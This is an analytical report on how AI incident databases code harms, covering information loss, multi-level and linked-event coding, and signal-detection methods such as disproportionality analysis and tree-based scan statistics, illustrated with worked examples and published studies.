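To see how much information a single label can lose, suppose a database has 100 incidents and three levels of harm matter: individual, institution and society.

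| Levels harmed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Individual only | 40 |
| Individual and institution | 30 |
| Individual, institution and society | 20 |
| Society only | 10 |

Altogether, 90 incidents harmed individuals, 50 harmed institutions and 30 harmed society.

Entropy measures how much an analyst learns, on average, by finding out which of these patterns an incident has. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If p is the share of incidents with a given pattern, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the patterns:

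−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.85 bits

Suppose that coders record only the most direct harm, and that this is the individual harm whenever there is one. They enter "individual" 90 times and "society" 10 times. The entropy of those labels is 0.47 bits, so the rule loses 1.38 of the 1.85 bits. The rule leaves out all 50 institutional harms and 20 of the 30 harms to society.

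The coders could instead record the widest harm, entering "individual" 40 times, "institution" 30 times and "society" 30 times. These labels have an entropy of 1.57 bits, so the loss is only 0.28 bits, the smallest possible when sorting these four patterns into three labels. But the chart would show 40 individual harms when there were 90, and 30 institutional harms when there were 50.

| Coding rule | Individual | Institution | Society | Bits lost |
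|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every level | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Most direct harm only | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.38 |
| Widest harm only | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.28 |
| One individual code and one code for anything wider | 90 | 60 combined | 60 combined | 0.49 |

The widest-harm rule scores well in bits because every incident labeled "institution" also harmed an individual, so an analyst who knows this can recover most of the patterns from the labels. Readers of the chart cannot know this, and it would not always be true in a real database.

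The size of the loss also depends on the mix of incidents. Three levels can combine in seven ways. If all seven were equally common, their entropy would be 2.81 bits, and the most-direct and widest-harm rules would each lose 1.43 bits. Designers could avoid any loss by giving each combination its own category, as with pre-coordinated medical codes. That takes seven categories for three levels and 15 for four, before the scheme distinguishes types of harm.

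### 1,331 incidents involving children

The last row of the table describes roughly the design that Jiao and colleagues used in October 2026. They collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two people coded each incident and settled their disagreements. They were to assign each incident one "internal" harm, to an individual or small group, and one "external" harm, to a population, institution, market or the environment. Each kind of harm has its own two-level tree with 11 top categories. Coders also chose one primary failure mode.

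The two harm codes were meant to measure how harm to a child relates to wider harm, instead of assuming a connection. The most frequent pairing was harm to a child's dignity or identity with toxic content circulating in a population. In 2023, for example, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, which then spread through messaging groups. Psychological harms to individuals, by contrast, occurred alongside several kinds of external harm.

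The pairings are informative about which wider harm accompanies which individual harm, but not about how often harm spreads. The published totals imply the following division:

| Codes on the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Internal and external harm | 1,219 |
| External harm only | 110 |
| Internal harm only | 0 |
| Neither | 2 |

According to these codes, every AI incident that harmed a child also harmed a population or institution. That is hard to believe, since one of the study's examples is a robot that knocked a child to the ground in a shopping centre. The coders probably found an external harm for every incident because the design required one. Two compulsory codes can therefore overstate the spread of harm, just as a single code understates it. The external field would be more useful with a "none reported" value and a rule that coders must cite a source for any wider harm.

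Coders also left 14 internal harm types and 24 external ones empty. Some, such as noise pollution, are irrelevant to most incidents involving children. But nobody used "dehumanization / objectification" either, although 316 incidents have the code for sexualised depictions of minors, which surely objectify them. "Anxiety / distress" is also empty, while the similar "emotional distress" has 36 incidents. When coders can choose only one type, a harm that usually accompanies a more conspicuous one may never appear in the counts, so an empty category is weak evidence that the harm is rare.

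A fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues coded the internal harm as loss of life, under Physical & Health, because they coded the reported outcome. They recorded the psychological process only through the failure mode, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which covers systems that seem more human than they are. Their total of 409 psychological harms therefore excludes one of the best-known cases of psychological harm from a chatbot. Yet the same paper lists the case as representative of its psychological cluster, which suggests that the single code fits it poorly.

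This may not be the only case. Overreliance or misleading design is the primary failure mode in 146 incidents, but only 49 of those have a psychological harm as their internal code. Some of the other 97 may involve no psychological harm, but coders may have found it in many of them and used the one available code for something else.

This study also scatters related harms across categories, as AIAAIC's tree does. "Toxic content" as an individual harm has 62 incidents under Psychological and 17 under Representation, Dignity & Social Identity. Each incident has only one internal code, so the two counts add up to 79 without double counting, but neither parent category shows that total. Toxic content is also the external harm in 467 incidents, some of which may already be among the 79.

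### The case for a single code

Defenders of the single code can reply that reports rarely document later harms, so extra fields would mostly stay empty. The premise has good support. *Beyond the Individual* argues that harm to society tends to appear long after people start using a system, and that the delay makes the harm and its cause harder to identify. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives examples of harms that seldom appear as incidents, such as the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about emotional dependence, which builds up in private and rarely produces an event that someone would report.

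But editors may add reports to a record over time. A newspaper may cover an injury, and a public inquiry may describe wider harm two years later. If the rule is to code the most direct harm, the code stays the same, however serious the wider harm. If the rule is to code the widest harm, the editor replaces "individual" with "society", and the count of individual harms falls by one even though the injury still happened. If each level has its own field, the editor can record the societal harm without changing the entry for the individual.

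The EU AI Act lets an incident fit several types of harm, even though its reporting deadlines depend on the type, which weakens the argument that law needs a single category. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions of an incident have to be reconciled because they determine who must do what, but that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions.

Judging each category separately can also cause regulators to miss serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria for when an incident needs an international response to ten incidents. Some kinds of event, such as a developer losing control of a model, qualify automatically. For others, a key test is whether the harm is severe (level 4 or above) in at least one category. Both the wave of deepfake images and the psychological harm to chatbot users scored level 3 in several categories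 and level 4 in none, and the scale had no rule for combining scores across categories. The team escalated both only by treating many separate interactions as one cluster. Because the team chose the incidents and wrote the criteria, these results don't show how often such incidents would be missed.

The strongest objection to extra codes is that they reduce agreement among coders. Medical coders, for example, agreed much less often on diagnosis lines with several findings than on lines with one. A second and third level would also give coders of AI incidents more to disagree about.

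Whether it is worth coding each level separately depends on how many mistakes coders make. If coders answered a yes-or-no question about each level for the 100 invented incidents and got one answer in ten wrong, they would on average report harm to individuals in 82 incidents, to institutions in 50 and to society in 34. The true figures are 90, 50 and 30. Perfect coders who recorded only the most direct harm would report 90, 0 and 10, which is much further from the truth. The error-prone coders' individual records would be less reliable than their totals, since about 5 of the 50 incidents they marked as harming an institution would be wrong.

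Coders who assign a single code still have to decide which harm is the most direct, and Abercrombie and colleagues warn that separating primary from secondary and tertiary effects is harder than it looks. In the Dutch case, one coder might choose the debts and another the discrimination.

### What plain facets lose

Recording every level recovers all 1.85 bits in the invented example, but it does not show how the harms were connected. Suppose an AI tool at one hospital misses signs of sepsis, several patients die, and the hospital pays compensation and loses its reputation. At another hospital, criminals use AI to break into the computers, the hospital has to cancel operations, and several patients die. A plain faceted record would look much the same for both, with harm to individuals and an organisation in the health sector. But the deaths led to the harm to the first hospital, whereas the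 deaths at the second resulted from the harm to the hospital. A cause facet would distinguish a faulty tool from an attack, but would not show which harm led to which.

The number of ways harms can be connected grows quickly as harms are added. If one harm starts an incident and each later harm has exactly one cause, two harms can be connected in two ways and three harms in nine. Those nine are six chains and three forks, in which one harm leads directly to the other two. A list of the harms' levels is the same in all nine cases.

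If every arrangement were equally common in the 100 invented incidents, the missing connections would mean losing another 0.93 bits per incident, more than three times what the widest-harm rule loses. The real figure would be lower, because harm probably moves from individuals to institutions more often than the other way. Still, replacing a single label with facets only partly helps an analyst who wants to know how harm spreads.

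Recording indirect harm doesn't necessarily show how harm spread. MIT's tracker rates the severity of reported direct and indirect harm across its harm categories. Readers can see from the ratings that an incident caused several kinds of harm, but not which harm led to which.

### Coding a cascade as linked events

A coder can preserve the connections between harms by treating each harm as a separate event and linking the events. Hoffmann calls the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm the "chain of harm", and CSET uses it to decide whether the system's behaviour led to the harm. Linked-event coding continues this chain past the first harm.

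The coder first gives each harm described in the sources its own row, with the harmed party, the level, the type of harm and a supporting source. The coder then enters which earlier event led to each harm, or "unknown" if no source states the connection. All the rows for an incident have the same incident number.

For example, suppose a city's ambulance service uses an AI system to decide which calls are urgent, and the system misjudges some of them.

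| Event | Harmed party | Level | Type of harm | Led to by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two callers | Individual | Death | The system's errors |
| 2 | Ambulance service | Institution | Legal costs, staff cuts | Event 1 |
| 3 | Later callers | Individual | Delayed treatment | Event 2 |
| 4 | City residents | Society | Loss of trust in emergency services | Events 1 and 3 |

The harm spreads from individuals to an institution and then to other individuals. A field that lists the levels would include "individual" only once, so it would not show that there were two sets of victims. The event in the last row also has two causes, which a tree could not show because each event in a tree has only one parent.

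Analysts can still produce simple totals from these records. They can find how many incidents harmed individuals by counting the distinct incident numbers on rows coded at the individual level, so the ambulance case counts once. They can count harms by counting rows, so the same case adds four. They can also answer questions that they could not answer with the other designs, such as how often harm to an institution led to further harm to individuals.

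In the Character.AI case, a coder would enter the boy's emotional dependence as one event and his death as another, and link them if a source connected the two. The case would then appear under both psychological harm and loss of life. Jiao and colleagues also recorded an external harm, damage to public health. The coder would need a source for that too, and might well leave it out.

The method can also represent harm that accumulates across incidents. If ten deepfakes together damage trust in an election, the harm to society can be one event with links from all ten incidents. A scheme that stores everything inside a single incident's record has no place for such an event.

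Despite these advantages, linking events takes more work and gives coders more to disagree about. Four events have six pairs that a coder might link, and ten events have 45. Coders also have to agree on which events to list before anyone can compare their links. The links are judgements about causation, and medical experts agreed much less on causation than on severity. None of the agreement studies on AI incidents tested links between harms, so it isn't known whether coders working from news reports would agree more or less than the medical experts did.

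An editor can reduce the work by having coders mark the levels first and add linked events only to incidents with more than one level. In the invented database, coders would add linked events to 50 of the 100 incidents. Incidents with several victims at the same level, such as the two sets of callers, would need an extra rule because a list of levels would not identify them.

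## Which designs reveal new systemic failures

Linked events can show how harm spread within one incident, but it is harder to notice that incidents in different places have something in common. A systemic failure pattern is a failure that recurs across separate incidents, systems or organisations because of something they share, such as a supplier, a set of training data or a policy. Analysts search the records for signals of these patterns. A signal is a combination of features that appears more often than expected and warrants investigation.

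An analyst may be looking for growth in a known category, an unusual combination of known features, or a failure that has no category yet. For each of these tasks, the analyst needs different things from a coding scheme.

| Task | Example | What the records need | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice growth in a known category | Voice-cloning scams become more common | A category that keeps its meaning from year to year | A stable tree or facet with one primary label |
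| Notice an unusual combination | Self-harm is unusually common in incidents with companion chatbots | Both features on every record | Separate facets, ideally with a tree of harms in one of them |
| Notice a failure with no category | A chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a web page, before any scheme covers this | The original reports, and a note of why no category fits | Any design that has a residual category and keeps the text |

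### Growth in a known category

A tree with one primary label per incident works well for finding growing categories of harm, because each incident counts once and the shares add up to 100%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses MIT's domain tree this way. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from a lack of capability or robustness fell. MIT also reports that the share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, and that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. By June 2026, malicious actors was the largest of the seven domains, with 567 of 1,498 incidents, compared with 314 for failures and limitations of AI systems, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026).

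A category's share of incidents can fall while its count rises. If capability failures go from 100 of 250 incidents to 120 of 400, their share drops from 40% to 30%. The fraud subdomain combines very different harms, so its total can't show which of them is growing, but a separate facet for the type of harm would. MIT advises readers to treat its tracker's trends as indicative, because the incidents are a biased sample and nobody has systematically validated the codes.

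Counts also rise when more people use AI or when journalists pay more attention to it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm separately from exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. The analyst estimates both for two periods and checks whether exposure and the harm per exposure rose or fell.

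| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falls | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data can't support a judgement on either trend, the answer is "Unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which people in the US sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm they counted was a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

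| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among the OECD's records | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The estimated share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%, although anyone who looked only at the databases would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. In a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the probability was 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". The label "Mitigating" is easy to misread, because the estimated number of harmful responses still grew by 1.6 million. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, which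 may hide differences between platforms and age groups.

Reporting delays can make a harm seem to decline. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average reporting delay of 170 days among 75 self-driving-car incidents in the AIID. The latest half-year of incident counts will therefore nearly always look better than it was. Abraham and colleagues also compared the database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing these cars. They concluded that statistical models of incident counts were not enough to tell which phase a harm had reached, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They recommend that a panel of experts decide this with the models' help.

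Drug regulators look for increases in reports at a fine level of detail. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a method for EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected side effects. Its developers tested it on past safety problems, such as a contamination that caused blood clots. They defined each problem broadly but ran the calculation separately for every Preferred Term, because a rise in any one of the related terms could have revealed the problem. An AI incident database could likewise check each of its narrowest categories for increases and use the broader ones for annual totals.

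These methods can only follow harms that somebody has already defined. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that theirs "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

### Unusual combinations

Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to find side effects that appear in a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. An analyst can apply this method to AI incidents by replacing the drug with a type of system and the side effect with a type of harm.

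Suppose a database has 2,000 incidents, of which 60 involve companion chatbots.

| | Self-harm | No self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| All other systems | 40 | 1,900 | 1,940 |

Self-harm occurs in 20% of the companion-chatbot incidents and 2.1% of the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 9.7. Under one common rule, which *Evaluation of pitolisant, sodium oxybate, solriamfetol, and modafinil* applies to narcolepsy drugs, a signal needs a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the combination, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is about 74 here, so the invented signal easily passes.

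The calculation requires each record to include both the type of system and the type of harm, which a single-label tree rarely allows. Two facets are enough if the harm facet allows several values.

The ratio compares incidents with other incidents and doesn't measure how many people use companion chatbots safely. It also depends on what else is in the database. If editors added 1,000 fraud incidents with no self-harm, the ratio for companion chatbots would rise to 14.7 although nothing about the chatbots had changed. Since fraud is the growing category in MIT's data, signals for other harms may strengthen for this reason alone. Analysts can check by repeating the calculation without the fraud incidents.

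Finding a systemic failure also requires a facet that records what the incidents share. If ten hospitals and banks buy software that runs on the same faulty model, the incidents will have different sectors, deployers and harms, and only a field for the underlying model will connect them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes grouping incidents by shared root cause, which may be technical, contextual or related to the system's capabilities, with a different time window for each. However, coders would often have to enter "unknown" for the cause, as Kumar and colleagues did.

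### How coding errors hide a signal

Unreliable codes weaken signals substantially. Suppose a coder gets the self-harm label wrong in a random 10% of the 2,000 incidents. On average, the coder correctly labels 10.8 of the 12 true self-harm cases involving companion chatbots and wrongly labels 4.8 of the other 48 companion-chatbot incidents. Among the remaining systems, the coder correctly labels 36 of the 40 true cases but wrongly labels 190 others.

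| | True cases of self-harm | Incidents coded as self-harm | Share of those codes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots (60) | 12 | 15.6 | 69% |
| All other systems (1,940) | 40 | 226 | 16% |

The two rates are now 26% and 11.6%, so the ratio falls from 9.7 to 2.2. The ratio would vary with which labels were wrong, and about one time in four it would be below the usual minimum of 2. Two coders who each made such errors independently would agree on 82% of the incidents, but their kappa would be only 0.15, and a kappa that low is a reason not to search these codes for signals.

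False labels cause almost all of the drop in the ratio. If the coder missed 10% of the true cases but never added a false one, the ratio would still be 9.7. If the coder found every true case but wrongly added self-harm to 10% of the rest, it would be 2.4. Requiring coders to back each label with a quotation, as the DISC data set's codebook does, should therefore help analysts find signals, even if it makes coders miss some real harm.

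Coding errors can also create a false signal. If coders expect to find self-harm in incidents with companion chatbots and look harder for it there, the ratio will rise even if the systems don't differ. Analysts can reduce this risk by having one coder assign the type of system and another assign the harm from a description that omits the product's name.

Another remedy is to check a sample of the labels and correct the counts. Precision is the share of labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the coder found. The corrected count is the number of labels multiplied by precision and divided by recall. For companion chatbots that gives 15.6 × 0.69 ÷ 0.9 = 12, and for the other systems 226 × 0.16 ÷ 0.9 = 40, so the ratio returns to 9.7. The analyst has to measure precision separately for the two groups, because using the overall precision of 19% for both would leave the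 ratio at 2.2.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) made a correction of this kind in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk, and a person checked samples of the results. Precision, the share of incidents given a label that belong under it, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. It was 13% for attacks on the numerical indexes that AI systems use to search documents, which the language models confused with attacks on training data. However, none of the precision checks covered the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, so the correction for these relied on an assumption. An analyst comparing them with the other incidents, which came from software-vulnerability databases, might mistake a difference in coding accuracy for a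 difference in risk.

### Small numbers and many comparisons

Many combinations of facets contain few incidents or none. The taxonomy in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* has 41 harms and 14 failure modes, which form 574 possible pairs, but the study applied it to only 499 incidents.

Ratios based on small counts are unstable. If chance would produce 0.05 incidents of some combination and the database has one, the combination is 20 times as common as expected, but a single incident is weak evidence of a pattern. Requiring at least three reports keeps such cases from being flagged. Some drug-safety methods instead pull ratios based on small counts towards 1 (shrinkage). A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count, so the single incident scores 1.5 ÷ 0.55 = 2.7 instead of 20. In the companion-chatbot example, which has 12 cases of self-harm where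 chance would produce 1.56, the score only falls from 7.7 to 6.1.

Both remedies delay the discovery of rare failures. A combination that has killed two people would not meet the minimum of three, so somebody should still read every report of a very severe incident.

Testing many combinations also produces false signals. If an analyst tests all 574 pairs and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 29 pairs could pass even if no real pattern existed. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests gives a stricter limit of about 0.009%, but weak real signals will then fail too. A good alternative is to search older records for promising combinations and test only those on newer records.

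Merging categories reduces both problems but hides differences between the merged harms, as the DISC comparison of 24 subdomains with seven domains showed. Analysts therefore need a way to use narrow and broad categories together.

### Testing every branch of a tree

The tree-based scan statistic tests every category in a tree, from narrow to broad, and adjusts for the number of tests. The statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues proposed it in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease, and drug-safety researchers adopted it a decade later. With this method, a tree can help find patterns as well as add up totals.

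Suppose the database of 2,000 incidents assigns each incident one harm from a tree of harms, and the tree's branch for psychological harm has four narrow categories. Sixty incidents, or 3% of the total, involve companion chatbots. Each narrow category has 40 incidents, four of which involve companion chatbots.

| | All incidents | Expected with companion chatbots | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
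| Each narrow category | 40 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| The whole branch | 160 | 4.8 | 16 | 9.3 |

Finding four cases in a category where chance would produce 1.2 is not very surprising, because with a few dozen categories in the tree, one or two would probably look like that by luck. Finding sixteen cases in a branch where chance would produce 4.8 would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. The pattern is clear only at the branch level because companion chatbots cause several related harms, none of them often enough to stand out.

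The score compares two explanations of the data. One is that companion chatbots have the same share of incidents throughout the tree, and the other is that their share is higher in one branch than elsewhere. With the formula in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, and with a constant subtracted so that "no difference" scores zero, it is

score = c ln(c ÷ x) + (C − c) ln((C − c) ÷ (X − x)) − C ln(C ÷ X)

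Here c is the number of companion-chatbot incidents in the branch, x is the number of all incidents in the branch, and C and X are the corresponding numbers for the whole tree. For the branch in the example, c = 16, x = 160, C = 60 and X = 2,000. The program calculates the score for every category and branch where the share is higher than in the rest of the tree, and keeps the highest score.

To test whether the highest score could be due to chance, the program generates many random data sets, for instance 999, in which companion chatbots have the same share in every branch, and finds the highest score in each. The real highest score counts as a signal at the 5% level if it exceeds at least 950 of the 999 random ones. This accounts for multiple testing because the random data sets have just as many branches where a high score could occur by chance.

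*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies, of which sixteen applied the method to vaccine safety and ten to drug safety. In studies of simulated data and of Korean reports on pneumonia vaccines, TreeScan detected signals well without too many false alarms. In one simulation, however, it produced inaccurate alerts and too many false positives when samples were small and some categories had no background cases. This weakness matters for AI incident databases, which are small and have many empty categories. *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* describes a version for trees with many zeros.

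A scan can only find patterns that follow the branches. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* explains that MedDRA puts a heart attack and the blood test result that reveals it in different branches. A scan would therefore never count them together. MIT's domain tree would likewise separate the deliberate and accidental false content produced by one faulty model. Analysts can add their own groupings to the scan, much like MedDRA's standardised queries, and reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration have built a set of such groupings for judging new drugs.

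The choice of terms can also make an old problem look new. In one trial that Schroll and colleagues reviewed, coders needed 267 terms with MedDRA and 169 with an older dictionary, and the list of the ten most common side effects changed substantially. In another comparison, of 204 reports about drugs on the market, the product's label listed 13 events under the older vocabulary's term but not under MedDRA's. Anyone comparing the MedDRA codes with the label would have mistaken these for unknown side effects. People who maintain an AI incident database should therefore expect a burst of false signals when they change its taxonomy.

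### Who gets hurt: two conflicting answers

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* contains the most detailed published cross-tabulation of AI incidents. Two coders read 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, and for each recorded up to two harmed parties, up to two harms and every contributing failure mode. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. The most common failure mode was malicious use, with 198 cases.

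Combining facets revealed patterns that no single facet shows. Among incidents coded as both "hallucination" (a model made something up) and harm to human rights or civil liberties, all but one involved false information in a court case. These cases usually had a second failure mode, because a professional had not checked the output. Either category alone would have grouped them with different incidents, such as harmless errors or surveillance.

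The study ranks combinations of codes by how often they occur, without comparing them with what chance would produce. Malicious use is so common that it would often appear beside other codes by chance, so its combination with financial harm may be less distinctive than it looks. A disproportionality analysis of the same codes would test this.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), which used a language model to classify 639 incidents from the AIID, reached the opposite conclusion about victims. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, they found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system and that most harms were not malicious.

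One explanation is that the studies covered different technology. The 639 incidents involved all kinds of AI, including systems that make decisions about people who are present, whereas generative AI makes it easy to harm someone who is absent. Research on speech generators supports this explanation, since it also found that most victims were not users.

But the difference in technology probably isn't the whole explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* also covered all kinds of AI in the AIID and found harm to users in only 35% of incidents. It counts a person whom a system scans at a border crossing as a member of the public rather than a user, because they had no alternative. Another coder could reasonably say that this person was interacting with the system.

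The coding rules in the 499-incident study may also have affected the result. If an incident had more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the party harmed. This favours communities and society over a single user. If it was unclear from the reports whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. Someone could test these explanations by recoding one set of incidents under both studies' rules. Until then, a claim about who AI usually harms should state the kind of AI and the definition of a user.

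### Failures with no category

Statistics on existing codes cannot detect a failure that the codes don't describe. Analysts usually look for such failures in the residual category, but a rise in its total is weak evidence. Suppose coders put about 20 incidents a year under "other". If a new failure adds five, the total is 25, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one year in six. The total would have to reach about 36 before anyone could be confident that something had changed.

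The residual category is more useful if coders record why they chose it. The report may have too little detail, the incident may be outside the scheme's scope, or the incident may be clear and in scope but fit no category. Only incidents of the third kind are likely to reveal new failures. In the study by Lambros and Wilson, the models marked 2,394 incidents as out of scope, and many of these were well-understood harms, such as biased hiring tools, that weren't weaknesses in language models.

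Many new failures never reach the residual category because coders choose the nearest existing label instead, so somebody should also read the incidents in the broad categories. The 499-incident study found a new type of harm this way, "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their submission pages. Earlier taxonomies covered the long-term threat to human creativity but not the immediate burden on the people who have to sort through the material.

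Reading every entry is still feasible for a small database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) discusses patterns among the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, about 11 a week. The OECD's monitor is too large to read in full, with more than 14,500 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them.

For larger collections, a program can group reports by their text. It converts each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then groups reports whose embeddings are close together, and a person reads each group to see whether the incidents share a failure. This method needs no categories, so it can work even when the coding scheme is poor.

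The groups may, however, reflect how journalists write more than what went wrong. Ten articles about one lawsuit will form a tight group and look like a recurring failure. Of the 77 records about chatbots and self-harm that the OECD's monitor held for 2025, only three were separate individual cases. The rest were duplicates or articles about the trend. Duplicates therefore have to be removed before grouping, but a wrong merge would erase an incident. For that reason, when Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases, they instructed their model to keep uncertain matches separate.

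*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) shows the value and limits of automatic grouping. The researchers collected 37,401 mentions of risk from the documentation developers publish with AI models. A language model rewrote each mention as a short phrase, and a program then matched phrases with similar wording and meaning. A manual check found that this removed only some of the duplicates, so two researchers removed the rest by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks. Incident reports would probably also group better if a model first reduced each one to a sentence about what failed and why, because company and place names would no longer influence the result.

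### Recoding old records

Once editors add a category, they need to know whether the failure is new or happened before but had no category. If they apply the category only to later incidents, the failure will seem to begin in the year they added it. Language models make it affordable to recode the whole database instead. The recoding has to include incidents that already have a category, since many early cases will be under the nearest label rather than "other".

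Rao and colleagues used a model to recode all 869 incidents then in the AIID into two taxonomies. The model classified each incident three times, and they kept the categories that appeared at least twice. If a model gets a yes-or-no label wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three runs reduces the error rate to 2.8%. In the companion-chatbot example, that would raise the ratio from 2.2 to 4.6.

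However, repetition won't help if a model misunderstands a category, because it will make the same mistake in every run. Rao and colleagues therefore also tested the model on risks that people had already sorted into MIT's seven domains, and it chose the same domain for 83% of them. Many of the mismatches involved risks that fitted two domains, such as misuse and system failure. Researchers should check any recoding against a sample of incidents coded by people, separately for each period, because older reports may describe a failure less clearly. A report from 2018 might not mention how attached someone had become to a chatbot, since few journalists would have thought to ask.

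Recoding also lets analysts test old taxonomies more fairly. Rao and colleagues applied the same categories to incidents, developers' documentation and risks that researchers had written about. They found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents but received little attention from either developers or researchers. A taxonomy based only on researchers' predictions might therefore have too few categories for the harms most often recorded in incident databases.

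### Harms that no coding scheme can show

A coding scheme can only describe incidents that reach the database, and Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions for this. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Small differences at each step compound. If a harm has an 80% chance of meeting each condition, about 26% of cases reach the database. With a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do.

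Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain publicly are the most likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. No one person can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it, so the company may eventually replace the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Even the best facets and most reliable coders would not help, because there would be no record to code.

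Slow harms, which often produce no event to report, may fall mostly on users. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* gives declining critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation as examples. Its finding that most victims are not users could therefore partly reflect which harms make the news. Jiao and colleagues similarly argue that malicious exploitation dominates recent reports about children partly because it is visible and alarming.

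Some incidents also stay hidden because students and employees conceal forbidden uses of AI, and companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in testing. Companies may not know about every failure either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Legal reporting duties may not fill the public databases, because the EU AI Act doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive.

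Incident databases can also undercount very common harms. When sexual deepfakes become widespread, news stories cover a shrinking fraction of them, so the number of stories is a poor measure of the number of victims. For harms this common, or too private to be reported, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. The estimate of 4 million harmful chatbot responses in 2025 came from such sources, while the AIID had 12 matching records.
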